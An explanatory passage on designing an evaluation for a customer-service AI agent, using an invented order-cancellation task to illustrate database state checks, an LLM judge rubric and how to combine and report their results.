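An invented shop task has all these elements. A customer asks the agent to cancel order W381, refund the right amount and explain the policy, and the shop requires its agents to be polite. The customer paid $120 by card for headphones two days ago. Cancelling is free for 24 hours, and after that the shop keeps 10%, so the correct refund is $108. The agent must tell the customer about the fee and get their agreement before cancelling.

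Code can read the order and the refund from the shop's database, and only one refund is correct. The amount depends on the time since the order, but the simulated shop's clock starts at the same moment in every run, so a stored reference is enough. The state checks test three predicates:

- the status of order W381 is "cancelled";
- there is exactly one new refund, for $108, to the card that paid for the order;
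- nothing else in the database has changed, apart from notes and logs.

The customer can agree in many ways, and the agent can explain the policy in many ways, so these criteria go to a judge, along with politeness. The judge gets the policy, the conversation, and the tool calls with their results. Its rubric is:

- **Consent.** Before the cancellation call, the agent told the customer about the $12 fee and the customer agreed.
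- **Explanation.** The agent said that the fee applies because more than 24 hours have passed, and said nothing false about the policy.
- **Politeness.** The agent did not insult, mock or blame the customer. Short or formal messages pass.

*MM-ToolSandBox* gives its judge some instructions worth borrowing. The judge should check the agent's claims against tool results and database changes, accept extra information if it is correct, and require a particular sequence of tools only if the task does. Anthropic also suggests using a separate judge for each criterion and letting each judge answer "unknown" when the evidence is insufficient. In this example, a person decides those cases.

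A run passes only if all three predicates hold and the judge passes all three criteria. If any predicate fails, the software doesn't call the judge.

| Run | State checks | Consent | Explanation | Politeness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: explains the fee, gets agreement, cancels and refunds $108 | 3 of 3 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B: has the same conversation but enters a refund of $120 | 2 of 3 | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | Fail |
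| C: does the same as A but adds "Read the policy next time" | 3 of 3 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

A judge that read only the conversation would probably pass run B, because the agent promised the correct refund. If the six criteria were averaged, B and C would both score 5/6, although the agent paid out the wrong amount in B and was only rude in C. The developer should therefore publish the pass rate for the state checks (two of three) next to the overall pass rate (one of three). A shop that tolerates some rudeness could also take politeness out of the rule and report it separately.

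Requiring a run to pass the state checks and every judge criterion makes false fails more common. If the state checks as a whole and each of three judge criteria accept 95% of good runs, and their errors are independent, the evaluator accepts only 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of good runs. Before adding a criterion to the rule, the developer should consider whether failing it means the agent failed the task.

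The predicates can also be too narrow. Suppose the policy lets customers take the full $120 as store credit, and one customer prefers this. The agent issues the credit, but the run fails because there is no card refund. The judge can't change this verdict, but the developer can have it read a sample of the failed runs and send any that look successful to a person. If the person agrees that a run succeeded, the developer adds store credit to the predicate and rescores all the saved runs.
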